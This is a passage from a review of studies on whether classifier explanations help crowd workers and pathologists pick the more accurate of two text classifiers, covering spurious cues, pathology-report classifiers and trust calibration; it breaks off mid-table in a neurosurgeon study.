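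Workers could identify the better model with either method when the alternative was the bad model, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. When the alternative was the medium model, workers who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance and preferred the worse model on nearly half of the questions, even though the 20-point gap between the models is five times the gap between the hospital's two classifiers. The difference between the methods was significant in this comparison (p < 0.001).

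González and colleagues also asked workers to describe how the worse model would fail. In comparisons that included the bad model, 70% to 80% of the comments were generic, for example that the model was probably incorrect. In the harder comparison, half of the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with only about 15% of the comments on plain gradients.

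Integrated gradients is not necessarily a worse method, since González and colleagues leave open the possibility that it is more faithful. If it is, the workers saw an accurate picture of two models that both use odd-looking words, but could not tell which of those words mattered. The researchers suggest that an engineer might have made better use of the same display.

The belief-bias explanation is less certain than the numbers, because nobody measured what the workers believed, and workers who saw plain gradients did well on the same pair of models. The experiment also had no group that chose between the models without explanations. If the researchers divided the workers evenly, each figure in the table comes from only 12 people, so a few careless workers could have changed it noticeably. The experiment is still good evidence that success with an obviously bad model does little to predict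 success with a mediocre one.

González and colleagues reduced the role of belief by adding the bad model, the medium model and, in the first experiment, passages with extra sentences that fool models but not people. For future experiments, they recommend giving clearer instructions and removing questions with several right answers, because people fill gaps with what they already believe. They also recommend paying workers for accuracy instead of speed, since time pressure makes belief bias worse, and inventing a subject that participants know nothing about, such as the diets of aliens. An invented subject would make the experiment cleaner, but a pathologist comparing two products will always have beliefs about pathology.

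### "Problems" in positive reviews

Users' beliefs about which words predict a class can be wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and found many useful words that seemed to predict the wrong sentiment. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

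Whether a word predicts a positive or negative review can depend on the product. "Minutes" predicted a positive review of a car product, which a customer might install in five minutes, but a negative review of a pet product, which a dog might destroy within minutes.

These words were predictive beyond the training data. The classifiers had F1 scores of at least 0.90 on new reviews, and the researchers used only words whose removal made a classifier significantly worse. A user who rejected a classifier for relying on "problems" would be objecting to a word that made it more accurate. TOKI would probably also wrongly mark the classifier down, since "problems" has little to do with "positive".

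The phrase explanations described earlier could clear up confusion about the word "problems" by showing "no more problems" as a unit. They would help less with "fit", because the reason there is what customers bother to mention. One participant made a similar point about "works", saying that people are rarely happy just because something works.

### Which aids helped people accept odd words

Qu and colleagues then tested three aids with 300 crowd workers. The first was a pie chart showing how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative. The second was a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word. The third was a set of common phrases built around the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes".

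Each worker judged four odd words using one of six interfaces, with 50 workers per interface. They said whether the word was a sign of a positive or a negative review, listed situations in which someone might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without any aid, workers correctly chose positive or negative half the time, the same as guessing. They both chose correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of their answers.

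The pie chart made workers significantly more likely to judge the direction correctly and to accept the word. But it didn't help them list valid situations, and they didn't find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. The list of reviews took longer to read and didn't significantly improve their judgement of direction. Phrases improved their judgement of direction and helped them list valid situations, but the effect on acceptance was not quite significant (p = 0.056).

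Combining the pie chart with either reviews or phrases worked best. Workers made more correct judgements and rated the system more understandable and trustworthy, although they were no more confident in their answers. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it works.

This warning matters even more when choosing between classifiers. Every word in the experiment was useful, so the right answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes. The study therefore shows that the aids make people more willing to accept odd words as evidence, but not that they help people tell useful ones from spurious ones.

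The pie chart could easily encourage users to trust the worse classifier here. For "Posting" in the newsgroup data, it would show almost nothing but atheism, making the word look like excellent evidence for that class. Sample documents would be safer in this case, because a reader could see that the word comes from the post's header.

### Misreading the highlights

Users can also misjudge how much a highlighted word matters to the classifier, even when the colours show its score correctly. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 laypeople sentences from Wikipedia with words coloured by importance. Participants rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences had been to a fact-checking model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people read the colours as intended, their rating of a word should depend only on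 its colour.

How important a word seemed also depended on the words next to it. When the researchers assigned scores at random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two words as a unit. When neighbouring words didn't belong together, a strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem less important. The researchers found both effects again with real Shapley-based scores, but mainly from the word on the right.

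The word's length, capitalisation and grammatical role also affected the ratings, which confirmed an earlier study of restaurant reviews by Schuff and others. Judging by the test statistics, the word's own colour had by far the strongest influence. Jacovi and colleagues present their result as proof that such distortions exist, but the distortions may be smaller or larger in other displays.

When a pathologist compares two classifiers on the same report, the effect of word length should largely cancel out, because both displays contain the same words. The effect of neighbouring words does not, because the classifiers can score those words differently. If A and B give "carcinoma" the same moderate score, but B also colours "invasive" strongly, the pathologist may think that "carcinoma" contributes more to B's prediction than to A's.

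A bad classifier's explanation can also easily seem sensible because people readily invent reasons for what they see. In another experiment by Schuff and others, which Qu and colleagues cite, participants saw randomly highlighted words in reviews and made up explanations for why those words were predictive.

### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

Users sometimes rely on explanations both to see which words led to a prediction and to decide whether it is right. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge a model's answers to questions about short texts. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones.

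Those who found the explanations more helpful judged the answers less accurately. The correlation between helpfulness and performance was −0.26, and the correlation between trust in the model and performance was −0.38. Four of the conditions used highlighting:

| | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| **Integrated gradients** | 81% |
| **No explanation** | 79% |
| **Layer-wise relevance propagation, adapted for transformers** | 73% |
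| **Words highlighted by people** | 72% |
| **Only the answer highlighted** | 72% |

On a five-point scale, participants rated integrated gradients 1.2 points less helpful than the human highlights, and they took longer to judge the answers with it. Pafla and colleagues speculate that an unhelpful display made people check the text more carefully. But the differences in the table are not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that any of the displays helped or hurt.

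The human highlights are a clear example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. People who had answered the questions themselves made the highlights, but participants believed they came from the model. Participants found them more helpful than highlights calculated from a language model, even though they contained no information about how such a model works. Pafla and colleagues call the habit of approving an explanation because it picks out the words you would have picked yourself "explanation confirmation bias", and they noticed it in themselves while preparing the study.

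The negative correlations between trust and performance arise partly because half of the answers in the study were wrong, which favors suspicious people. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50% here but 95% with a model that was right 95% of the time, where trust might well correlate with better performance.

The acceptance rates are more useful for comparing two classifiers. Suppose A is right on 92% of reports and B on 88%, and pathologists judge predictions about as well as these participants did. A would seem right on about 91% of reports and B on about 89%. The gap would shrink from four points to two because pathologists would accept many of B's extra mistakes as correct. If B's explanations were more persuasive, so that pathologists accepted 64% of its mistakes instead of 48%, the two would look equally accurate, and above 64% B would look better.

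### Faults that nobody has told the user about

In the newsgroup experiment, workers could recognise "Posting" as irrelevant once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also reveal faults that a user isn't looking for. Using images that included X-rays of hands and knees, they trained faulty models by adding a mark, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to every training image of one class. Adding the mark to a new image then made a faulty model predict that class more than 85% of the time.

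When an image contained the tag, feature attributions for the faulty model usually highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur, which has no obvious shape to highlight. They also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that ignored it. For a person choosing between two models, a false alarm is as harmful as a missed fault because it makes the sound model look as bad as the faulty one.

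When the images had no tag, the explanations gave users little reason to suspect the faulty model. The two models' explanations differed, but users had no way to tell from them what the difference meant. For three of the four attribution methods, their similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is low by the paper's rule of thumb.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew beforehand that the model might rely on a spurious mark. The table gives the median ratings.

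| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led participants to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when they had been given a warning.

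This test is stricter than the two-model choice task, in which a user only has to prefer the sound model. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was a point higher for the sound model than for the faulty one, even without a warning, so people choosing between the two might have done better than chance. This is only suggestive, because a few different ratings can move the median on a five-point scale by a whole point.

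A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the user doesn't know the spurious signal. According to its title, some of these methods "may be effective". Even if the explanations contain the necessary information, a user still has to notice it. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Bastings and others, which found that how well attributions expose a spurious signal depends on the task, the signal and the dataset.

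### When the user knows which words cannot matter

Defenders of explanations can reply that a pathologist is better placed than those participants, because a pathologist knows that a clinic's name doesn't make a mole cancerous and will object when an explanation highlights it. Adebayo and colleagues partly agree. They found that attributions can confirm a model's reliance on a spurious signal if the signal is visible, the user already suspects it, the inputs contain it, and the explanation is for the class associated with the signal.

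These conditions are hard to meet for pathology reports. An explanation can highlight a clinic's name, but a classifier might rely on a report's length or on whether it follows a template, and no single highlighted word would show this. The pathologist also has to see a report from the clinic whose name the classifier uses. Submodular pick makes this more likely, but six reports chosen at random may not include one. Finally, the pathologist has to be right that the highlighted word cannot matter, and the examples of "fit" and "problems" show that this is harder than it sounds.

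Once a pathologist suspects a particular word, there are better ways to check it than looking at more highlights. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, starts with documents in which the cue is present but the true class is not the one it suggests. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the suggested class more often on these documents than on documents without the cue:

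$$P(\hat{y} = k \mid \text{cue present},\, y \neq k) \;>\; \text{the rate when the cue is absent}$$

Here $k$ is the class that the cue suggests, $y$ is the true class and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. A hospital could take 100 benign reports that name the oncology clinic and 100 that don't. If B labels 30 of the first group and 8 of the second as cancer, the difference is far too large to be chance ($z \approx 4$). The clinic's benign cases might be harder to classify, so *UNMASK* uses this test only as a screen before it generates altered documents. The hospital can similarly delete the clinic's name from a report and run B again, which doesn't require a label.

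Even proof that B relies on the clinic's name doesn't show which classifier is more accurate. If 2% of the hospital's reports come from that clinic, and the name makes B wrong on half of them, the fault lowers B's accuracy by one percentage point. Faults that A's highlighted words don't show could easily lower A's accuracy by more.

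## Can pathologists tell the better classifier from its explanations?

No published study seems to have had pathologists or other clinicians choose between two text classifiers by looking at explanations. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from studies in which specialists judged the words a classifier used or rated explanations of programs that grade microscope slides.

The gap is less surprising given how little research on medical text deals with pathology. For *From admission to discharge* (2024), Klug, Beckh and colleagues screened 8,527 language-processing papers and found 185 about clinical work. Most of these used radiology reports, discharge letters or admission notes. Klug and colleagues add that hospitals have rarely adopted the methods.

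### One radiologist and three classifiers

The closest thing to an expert comparison uses MRI reports instead of pathology reports. Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, trained classifiers on 823 Dutch reports about patients with multiple sclerosis. The classifiers predicted whether each scan was for diagnosis, checking the disease's progression, or monitoring for complications. Three were versions of BERT. BERTje and RobBERT were pretrained on general Dutch text, and MedRoBERTa.nl on medical records.

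A radiologist specialising in neurology judged whether each word was valid evidence for a class, might be valid depending on context, or was wrong. "MRI" was wrong because every report is about an MRI scan. "Baseline" was valid for the diagnosis class, which included scans that set a new baseline. The researchers then used SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), LIME and integrated gradients to find the five most important words in each report, and calculated how much of the total importance fell on words the radiologist accepted or rejected.

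| | BERTje | MedRoBERTa.nl | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| **F1, averaged over the three classes** | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| **Accepted words, SHAP** | 56% | 38% | 51% |
| **Accepted words, LIME** | 54% | 41% | 52% |
| **Accepted words, integrated gradients** | 28% | 24% | 29% |
| **Rejected words, integrated gradients** | 40% | 23% | 9% |

The radiologist judged words and didn't choose a classifier. Someone who chose the classifier with the highest share of accepted words, under either SHAP or LIME, would have picked BERTje, which was also the most accurate. They would have ranked RobBERT second, although MedRoBERTa.nl was two points more accurate than RobBERT. RobBERT did have a higher average F1 than MedRoBERTa.nl, but that measure gives the 21 monitoring reports as much weight as the 531 progression reports. The two-point gap in accuracy may also be due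 to chance. If 10% of the reports were classified correctly by only one of these two classifiers, McNemar's statistic would be about 3.3, below the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

Integrated gradients would have made the best classifier, BERTje, look like the worst. For BERTje, it put 40% of the importance on words the radiologist rejected, compared with 9% for RobBERT. The method was probably unfaithful here, because BERTje's accuracy fell to 69% when it received only the five words that integrated gradients picked, and always guessing the most common class gives 65%. A radiologist could not tell this from the highlighted words.

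These percentages are averages over hundreds of reports, and a user who looks at only six would get a much noisier impression. SHAP assigned clearly valid words an average of 53% of the importance for BERTje and 49% for RobBERT, with a spread of about 26 points for each. If that spread is the standard deviation across reports, BERTje would have the higher average over six reports only about 60% of the time. It would beat MedRoBERTa.nl on this measure almost 90% of the time, although the two differ by only one point in accuracy.

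The radiologist also did not judge every word. Under SHAP, unjudged words made up 35% of BERTje's importance and 46% of MedRoBERTa.nl's. Among the judged words, the accepted share was about 86% for BERTje, 77% for RobBERT and 72% for MedRoBERTa.nl. The order stays the same, but RobBERT's lead over MedRoBERTa.nl shrinks from 13 points to about five.

### Five good words may not be the whole reason

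Rietberg and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers needed the highlighted words. BERTje's accuracy was 89% with only the five words SHAP highlighted and 87% with only the rest of the report, so either part was enough to classify most reports. Its accuracy was clearly lower in the same test with LIME, at 76% with only the highlighted words and 75% without them, although the researchers describe the results as similar to SHAP's.

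This redundancy makes it harder to judge a classifier by its top words. The classifier might have given the same answer without a word that looks wrong. Even if all five of SHAP's words look right, it may also rely on the wrong words elsewhere in the report, and those could matter at a hospital where doctors word their reports differently.

When asked to label 51 reports a second time, the radiologist gave a different label to 13, all of which early versions of the classifiers had consistently got wrong. The radiologist gave the same label both times to 24 reports chosen at random within each class. Difficult reports matter most for a comparison because two classifiers are most likely to differ on them, but even a specialist may struggle to say which classifier is right.

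### What pathologists know about the words

A pathologist can recognise good evidence that a crowd worker would probably reject. In *A BERT model generates diagnostically relevant semantic embeddings from pathology synopses*, Mu, Tizhoosh and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on short written summaries of bone-marrow samples. One of the classifier's most important words for "metastatic" was "clump", and its top word for "normal" was "remission". Both make sense to a specialist, because tumour cells that have spread to the marrow often form clumps, and doctors often read the marrow of a patient in remission as normal. A layperson might find "clump" meaningless and think that "remission" suggests cancer.

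Pathologists also know how diagnoses relate to each other. A lung cancer report may say "non-small cell carcinoma" in one place and "squamous carcinoma" in another. Squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, so the second phrase is more specific, though the two seem to contradict each other. If classifier A highlights "squamous" and classifier B highlights "non-small cell", a pathologist can tell that B has missed the more precise diagnosis.

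Hedged language is harder for pathologists to judge. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US cancer registries' coding rule for reports that say "non-small cell carcinoma consistent with adenocarcinoma". Registrars should record adenocarcinoma if a physician has confirmed it clinically or the patient received treatment for it, and otherwise non-small cell carcinoma. A pathologist would understand that "consistent with" expresses doubt, and might prefer a classifier that took those words into account. But the right code depends on what happened to the patient afterwards, which is in neither the report nor the explanation.

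Medical knowledge can also make it easier to excuse a suspicious word. *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning* (2023) analyzed a classifier for cancer pathology reports and identified "htn", short for hypertension, as important. The paper notes that other studies have linked hypertension to a higher risk of breast and prostate cancer. The word may have been useful because of that link, or because only some clinics mention hypertension in their reports, in which case "htn" would partly identify the clinic. A pathologist who knows about the link to cancer may be less likely to check for the second possibility than someone who doesn't.

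### The words specialists highlight and the words classifiers need

Knowing which words justify a diagnosis is different from knowing which words predict it. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, compared the two using 99,125 passages that tumour registrars at US cancer registries had highlighted to justify the cancer's primary site, such as breast or colon. The passages averaged about 14 words. Registrars are not pathologists, but they read such reports for a living.

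The researchers trained three versions of the same network, one on the highlighted passages alone, one on the reports with those passages removed, and one on the full reports. They tested each version on 22,012 other reports, with 69 sites as the possible labels.

| Training text | Accuracy | F1, averaged over the 69 sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted passages only** | 78.0% | 0.43 |
| **Reports without the passages** | 90.0% | 0.58 |
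| **Full reports** | 90.0% | 0.60 |

Removing the words that specialists considered decisive did not change accuracy but slightly lowered the average F1, which suggests that those words mattered more for rare cancers.

The network may still have relied on relevant words, because a report on a breast biopsy may mention the breast a dozen times, and removing one passage leaves most of those mentions in place. The 78% is also hard to interpret, because that version learned from 14-word passages and then classified full reports of about 550 words. Still, a network can clearly be accurate without the words a specialist would want it to use, and a pathologist would be wrong to reject it for not highlighting them.

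Metzner and colleagues also tried to make the network's attention more like the specialists'. Attention scores show how strongly a network weights each word at one stage of its calculation. When they added the highlighted passages to the training data, the high-scoring words overlapped most with the specialists' highlights, and accuracy was 90.4%. When they instead added a similar number of extra reports, accuracy was 90.8%, and the overlap was about as high on one of the network's two attention mechanisms and lower on the other. The network whose attention most resembled the specialists' was slightly less accurate, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

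Overlap was a better guide to single predictions. With every training method, overlap with specialists' highlights was higher on average when the prediction was right. This could help a pathologist decide which predictions to check if attention scores are a good explanation, but Metzner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether they are. An earlier comparison of classifiers for tumour registries, *Classification of cancer pathology reports* (2020), found attention unsatisfactory for interpreting predictions and used a different method.

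### Words that work at one hospital

A pathologist can explain why "invasive" suggests cancer, but would need data to know how often the word appears in benign reports at another hospital. It might appear often, in phrases like "no invasive component", at hospitals where pathologists routinely list what they did not find, and rarely at others. There seems to be no study of which words in pathology reports stay reliable from one hospital to the next.

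Research on slide images shows that such effects can be large. *Why Foundation Models in Pathology Are Failing* (2025) describes an evaluation in which most models' internal representations grouped images by hospital or scanner more than by type of cancer. The models performed much worse on images from new centres.

The review *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* may be too optimistic in saying that explanations let pathologists detect site-related shortcuts. In *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that attention maps of pathology images often highlight regions that do not directly influence the prediction. A pathologist using those maps to look for shortcuts could easily miss a real one or object to a harmless one.

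Testing classifiers on reports from other hospitals is a more reliable way to compare them than reading their explanations. *Hierarchical Classification System for Breast Cancer Specimen Report (HCSBC)* (2023) describes a classifier that displays important words, and also reports tests of it at Massachusetts General Hospital and the Mayo Clinic. Only the tests could show how well those words worked for classifying reports from these two other hospitals.

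### "In", "not" and "seen"

Explanations of pathology-report classifiers usually mix obviously sensible words with puzzling ones. Mu and colleagues' bone-marrow classifier is a good example. Haematopathologists, who specialise in blood and bone marrow, had labelled 500 summaries with 21 labels such as "normal" and "acute myeloid leukemia", and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.78. To find its important words, the researchers deleted each word in turn and recorded how much each label's score changed. They then added up the changes over all the summaries with that label.

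For most labels, the top word was the label's own name or abbreviation, such as "CML" for chronic myeloid leukemia. But "in", "not" and "seen" were among the top five words for several labels, and the researchers could find no obvious connection in meaning to those labels.

A pathologist might guess that "not" and "seen" come from the phrase "not seen", which reports use to rule something out. If so, the classifier is using good evidence that looks bad because the explanation lists the two words separately. An explanation that includes word combinations could show whether the classifier uses the two words together. The word "in" is harder to justify.

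Benign reports pose a different problem, because no word had much influence on the label "normal". Mu and colleagues consider this reasonable, since haematopathologists call a sample normal when they find nothing abnormal. But explanations of these reports may then give a hospital very little to judge when it compares two classifiers. A classifier that correctly found no sign of disease and one that overlooked an unfamiliar term for a tumour could have equally empty explanations.

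### Thirteen thousand explanations at the cancer registries

Dhaubhadel and colleagues used explanations on a much larger scale, to find out why a registry classifier made mistakes. The classifier learned from about 1.04 million pathology reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. It predicts five things about each tumour, including its site and its histology (the type of cancer seen under the microscope). When it had to answer every time, it chose the right histology from 599 possibilities in 78.6% of cases.

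The US National Cancer Institute requires 97% accuracy before registries can use such a classifier, so the researchers let it decline to answer. They added an "abstain" option to each task and trained the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - p_a)\left(-\sum_i t_i \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_a}\right) + \alpha \log \frac{1}{1 - p_a}$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of abstaining, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Abstaining reduces the first term, which is the penalty for a wrong answer, but increases the second. The training procedure adjusts $\alpha$, the price of abstaining, until the classifier meets its accuracy target on the reports it does answer.

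At the 97% target, the classifier gave a histology for only about 22% of reports and answered all five questions for 13%. It abstained on 88% of lung adenocarcinomas and gave no usable answers for non-small cell carcinoma.

A hospital comparing two products could easily misread these figures. The version that abstains is right on 97.5% of the reports it answers but on only 21% of all reports, while the version that always answers is right on 78.6%. The explanations could also mislead, because the reports the abstaining version answers tend to contain strong evidence for a single class, so their highlighted words will usually look convincing. A pathologist should therefore compare the two classifiers' explanations on the same reports, including those on which one abstains.

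The researchers explained the predictions by multiplying each input by its gradient. This takes one or two seconds per report, so they could explain about 13,000 reports. Their earlier study, *Why I'm not Answering* (2020), used LIME with 100,000 altered copies of each report, which was too slow for more than a few hundred reports.

Nobody can read that many explanations, so the researchers combined them. They added up each word's scores within a report and put the totals in a table with one row per report and one column per important word. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most, and plotted every report along the first two.

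On the plot of lung cancers, the reports formed three arms, for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma. A report far out on an arm contained strong evidence for that type. The mistakes turned out to have four main sources:

- **Label noise.** Some reports lay right on an arm but had a different label. Their text supported only the classifier's answer, so the label may have come from somewhere else.
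- **Conflicting evidence.** Other mistakes lay beside an arm because the report contained words for two types, such as "squamous" and "small".
- **Overlapping classes.** The labels treat non-small cell carcinoma and its subtypes as unrelated, so a report can fit two labels at once.
- **Too little information.** Some reports contained no words that would identify the histology.

The researchers checked the 29 reports that the classifier had wrongly labelled squamous cell carcinoma, and found that they fitted this interpretation.

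The label noise means that a pathologist could correctly approve of an explanation for a prediction that counts as wrong. In one example, the report describes an invasive ductal carcinoma and the classifier answered "ductal carcinoma", but the registry's label was "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma". Registrars often draw on several documents, and in this dataset all reports about the same tumour share one label, whatever each report contains.

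The opposite happened with some breast cancer reports that contained no words for a histology. The classifier still correctly answered "ductal carcinoma", presumably because 73% of the breast cancer reports in the study have that label. A pathologist would probably see no good reason for the prediction in its explanation, but guessing the most common type is sensible when the histology is missing from the report.

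Explanations can reveal faults in a pathology-report classifier, but here it took thousands of explanations, the registry's labels and a team of machine-learning specialists. The researchers analysed one classifier instead of choosing between two. They say they have not yet shown that acting on the results improves the classifier.

### Pathologists who tried an explanation tool

Giachelle, Marchesin and Silvello (2023) tested people on explanations of SKET, a program that combines hand-written rules with language models to extract findings such as "mild colon dysplasia" from pathology reports. An interface called SKET X shows which rules produced each finding. Nine pathologists and other experts watched two explanatory videos, used SKET X to analyse SKET's results, and answered questions with right and wrong answers.

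Almost all the participants understood how to use SKET X to explain the results. This measures their performance in understanding the tool, not in judging SKET's accuracy. They also rated SKET X's usability at 66.7 out of 100, which measures their opinion. Giachelle and colleagues call this score "quite good", although people who use the scale usually treat 68 as average.

SKET X has a tab that shows the results of two versions of SKET side by side, which is almost exactly the display needed for a two-model choice task. The researchers do not report asking anyone to use it to pick the more accurate version. They could have tested this with the same nine people, but a sample that small could have detected only a very large effect.

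### Fifteen pathologists in Augsburg

Most studies with pathologists concern images and collect opinions. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) showed 15 pathologists at University Hospital Augsburg a program that assigns Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. The pathologists rated five ways of highlighting the parts of a slide that had influenced the grade. Each evaluated one to five slides, for a total of 44 evaluations.

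The pathologists preferred Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, and ranked it first in 66% of the evaluations. Integrated gradients, which highlights scattered pixels, scored significantly lower for marking the right areas precisely (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for Grad-CAM++). In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologist agreed that explanations were helpful, and in 27 that they made the program more trustworthy.

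The study did not measure whether the pathologists graded slides better with explanations or could tell a good program from a bad one. The researchers chose ten slides on which the program was generally accurate, so more trust was appropriate. We can't tell whether the same explanations would also have increased trust in wrong grades. Manz and colleagues say that future studies should look at whether explanations help pathologists notice misclassifications.

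A mistake in the study is more revealing than the ratings. Each method had two displays, one for a specific grade and one for the program's overall attention. The overall display for Grad-CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM++, was inverted, so it highlighted the opposite of what it should have. The pathologists still ranked Grad-CAM second of the five methods.

The pathologists may not have paid much attention to the faulty display, since they preferred the other one in 33 of 44 evaluations. The researchers think the result reflects a preference for broad regions. A high ranking from pathologists evidently doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Some participants also had trouble distinguishing the explanation from the grade, and the colours made this harder because red usually marks malignant tissue.

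### Other opinions from pathologists

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) describe *The explainability paradox* as the first mixed-methods study of how users interact with explanations in digital pathology. They collected responses with an online questionnaire. Giachelle and colleagues cite the study as evidence that pathologists clearly prefer visual explanations. That is again a finding about opinion, and it doesn't show that visual explanations improve pathologists' judgements.

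Pathologists' preferences can also depend on which methods they compare. The Augsburg pathologists liked Grad-CAM better than most of the methods they saw, but in *HiGATE*, a study of a new method for tissue images, five pathologists gave Grad-CAM an average of 2.4 out of 5 for clinical trust and the new method 4.0. *HiGATE* also includes a test that doesn't depend on opinion, in which shuffling the features of the cells that the method rated most important lowered accuracy by 61%, compared with 19% for cells chosen at random. Without a test like this, a high rating could just mean that the display looks familiar.

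Pathologists may also like an explanation because they already know the model is accurate. In *An interactive and explainable AI approach* (2026), which deals with images of cells, pathologists gave positive feedback partly because of the system's high accuracy. Someone who knows a system's accuracy doesn't need to work it out from the explanations, so this feedback can't show whether the pathologists could have done so.

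Newer systems for pathology reports can give their reasons in sentences. In an interview with The Pathologist, a trade magazine, Ghulam Rasool describes a system in which several language models extract details such as the site and stage of a cancer, and each explains its choice. Other models then check the answers against the report. Written reasons are easier to read than coloured words, but a language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its answer.

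Pathologists may not agree on which written explanations are good. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists rated explanatory text from several Japanese-capable language models. Agreement between individual pathologists was at most 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement, and averaging all five ratings raised the reliability to at most 0.44. These texts did not explain a classifier's predictions, but if a hospital asked two pathologists which of two products had the better explanations, it might also get different answers.

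### What a direct test would take

Without seeing any explanations, a pathologist who marks six reports correctly picks the more accurate of the hospital's two classifiers about 60% of the time. If explanations raised this to 75%, an experiment would need about 150 pathologists who see explanations and another 150 who don't, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Augsburg study had 15 pathologists, although it recruited everyone in its department.

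Researchers could use fewer pathologists by having each one compare many pairs of classifiers. The pairs would need to include different kinds of fault, such as reliance on a clinic's name, too little training and poor handling of negation, because a pathologist may be good at spotting one but not the others. Cancer registries already have the reports, the classifiers and staff who check labels, so recruiting enough pathologists would probably be the hardest part.

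## Do explanations bring clinicians' trust into line with accuracy?

Many experiments have asked clinicians to decide cases with one model's help, usually from scans or patient data instead of text. These experiments are still relevant to choosing between two classifiers, because a clinician who can't use explanations to spot one model's errors will presumably struggle to tell which of two models makes more of them.

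### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Trust calibration is how well people's reliance on a system matches its accuracy. Over-reliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong, makes calibration worse. To measure either, researchers need a system that is right on some cases and wrong on others, so that they can compare how often people agree with its right answers and with its wrong ones. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better people are at relying on the system only when they should.

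The overall rate of agreement isn't enough to show that clinicians trust the right predictions. A pathologist who accepted a random 88% of classifier B's predictions would agree with it at a rate equal to its accuracy, but would be as likely to accept a mistake as a correct answer.

Suppose pathologists use classifier B, which is right on 88% of reports, first without explanations and then with them. A pathologist who rejects a prediction chooses the other class.

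| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 30% | 40% |
| **Gap** | **50 points** | **50 points** |
| All predictions accepted | 74% | 84% |
| Pathologists' final answers correct | 79% | 86% |

The explanations make the pathologists trust B more but don't help them tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Their final answers improve only because they accept more of B's predictions and B is usually right. If B were right half the time, the same changes in acceptance would leave 75% of the final answers correct in both columns. An experiment that reports only final accuracy can therefore make an explanation look informative when it is merely persuasive.

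Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that made people agree with the advice more often would have looked helpful. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

Agreement with the model can also overstate reliance on it, because a clinician may have reached the same wrong answer independently. Experiments avoid this problem when clinicians give their own answer before seeing the model's.

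### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and a colour map

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues gave 35 Canadian neurosurgeons brain scans from 25 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and asked whether each tumour was grade IV or a lower grade. The neurosurgeons answered first on their own, again after seeing a model's prediction, and a third time after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced the prediction. The researchers made the maps with SmoothGrad, which they chose from 16 methods because it was the most faithful to the model.

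The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The agreement rates below follow from the paper's counts of 759 decisions.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
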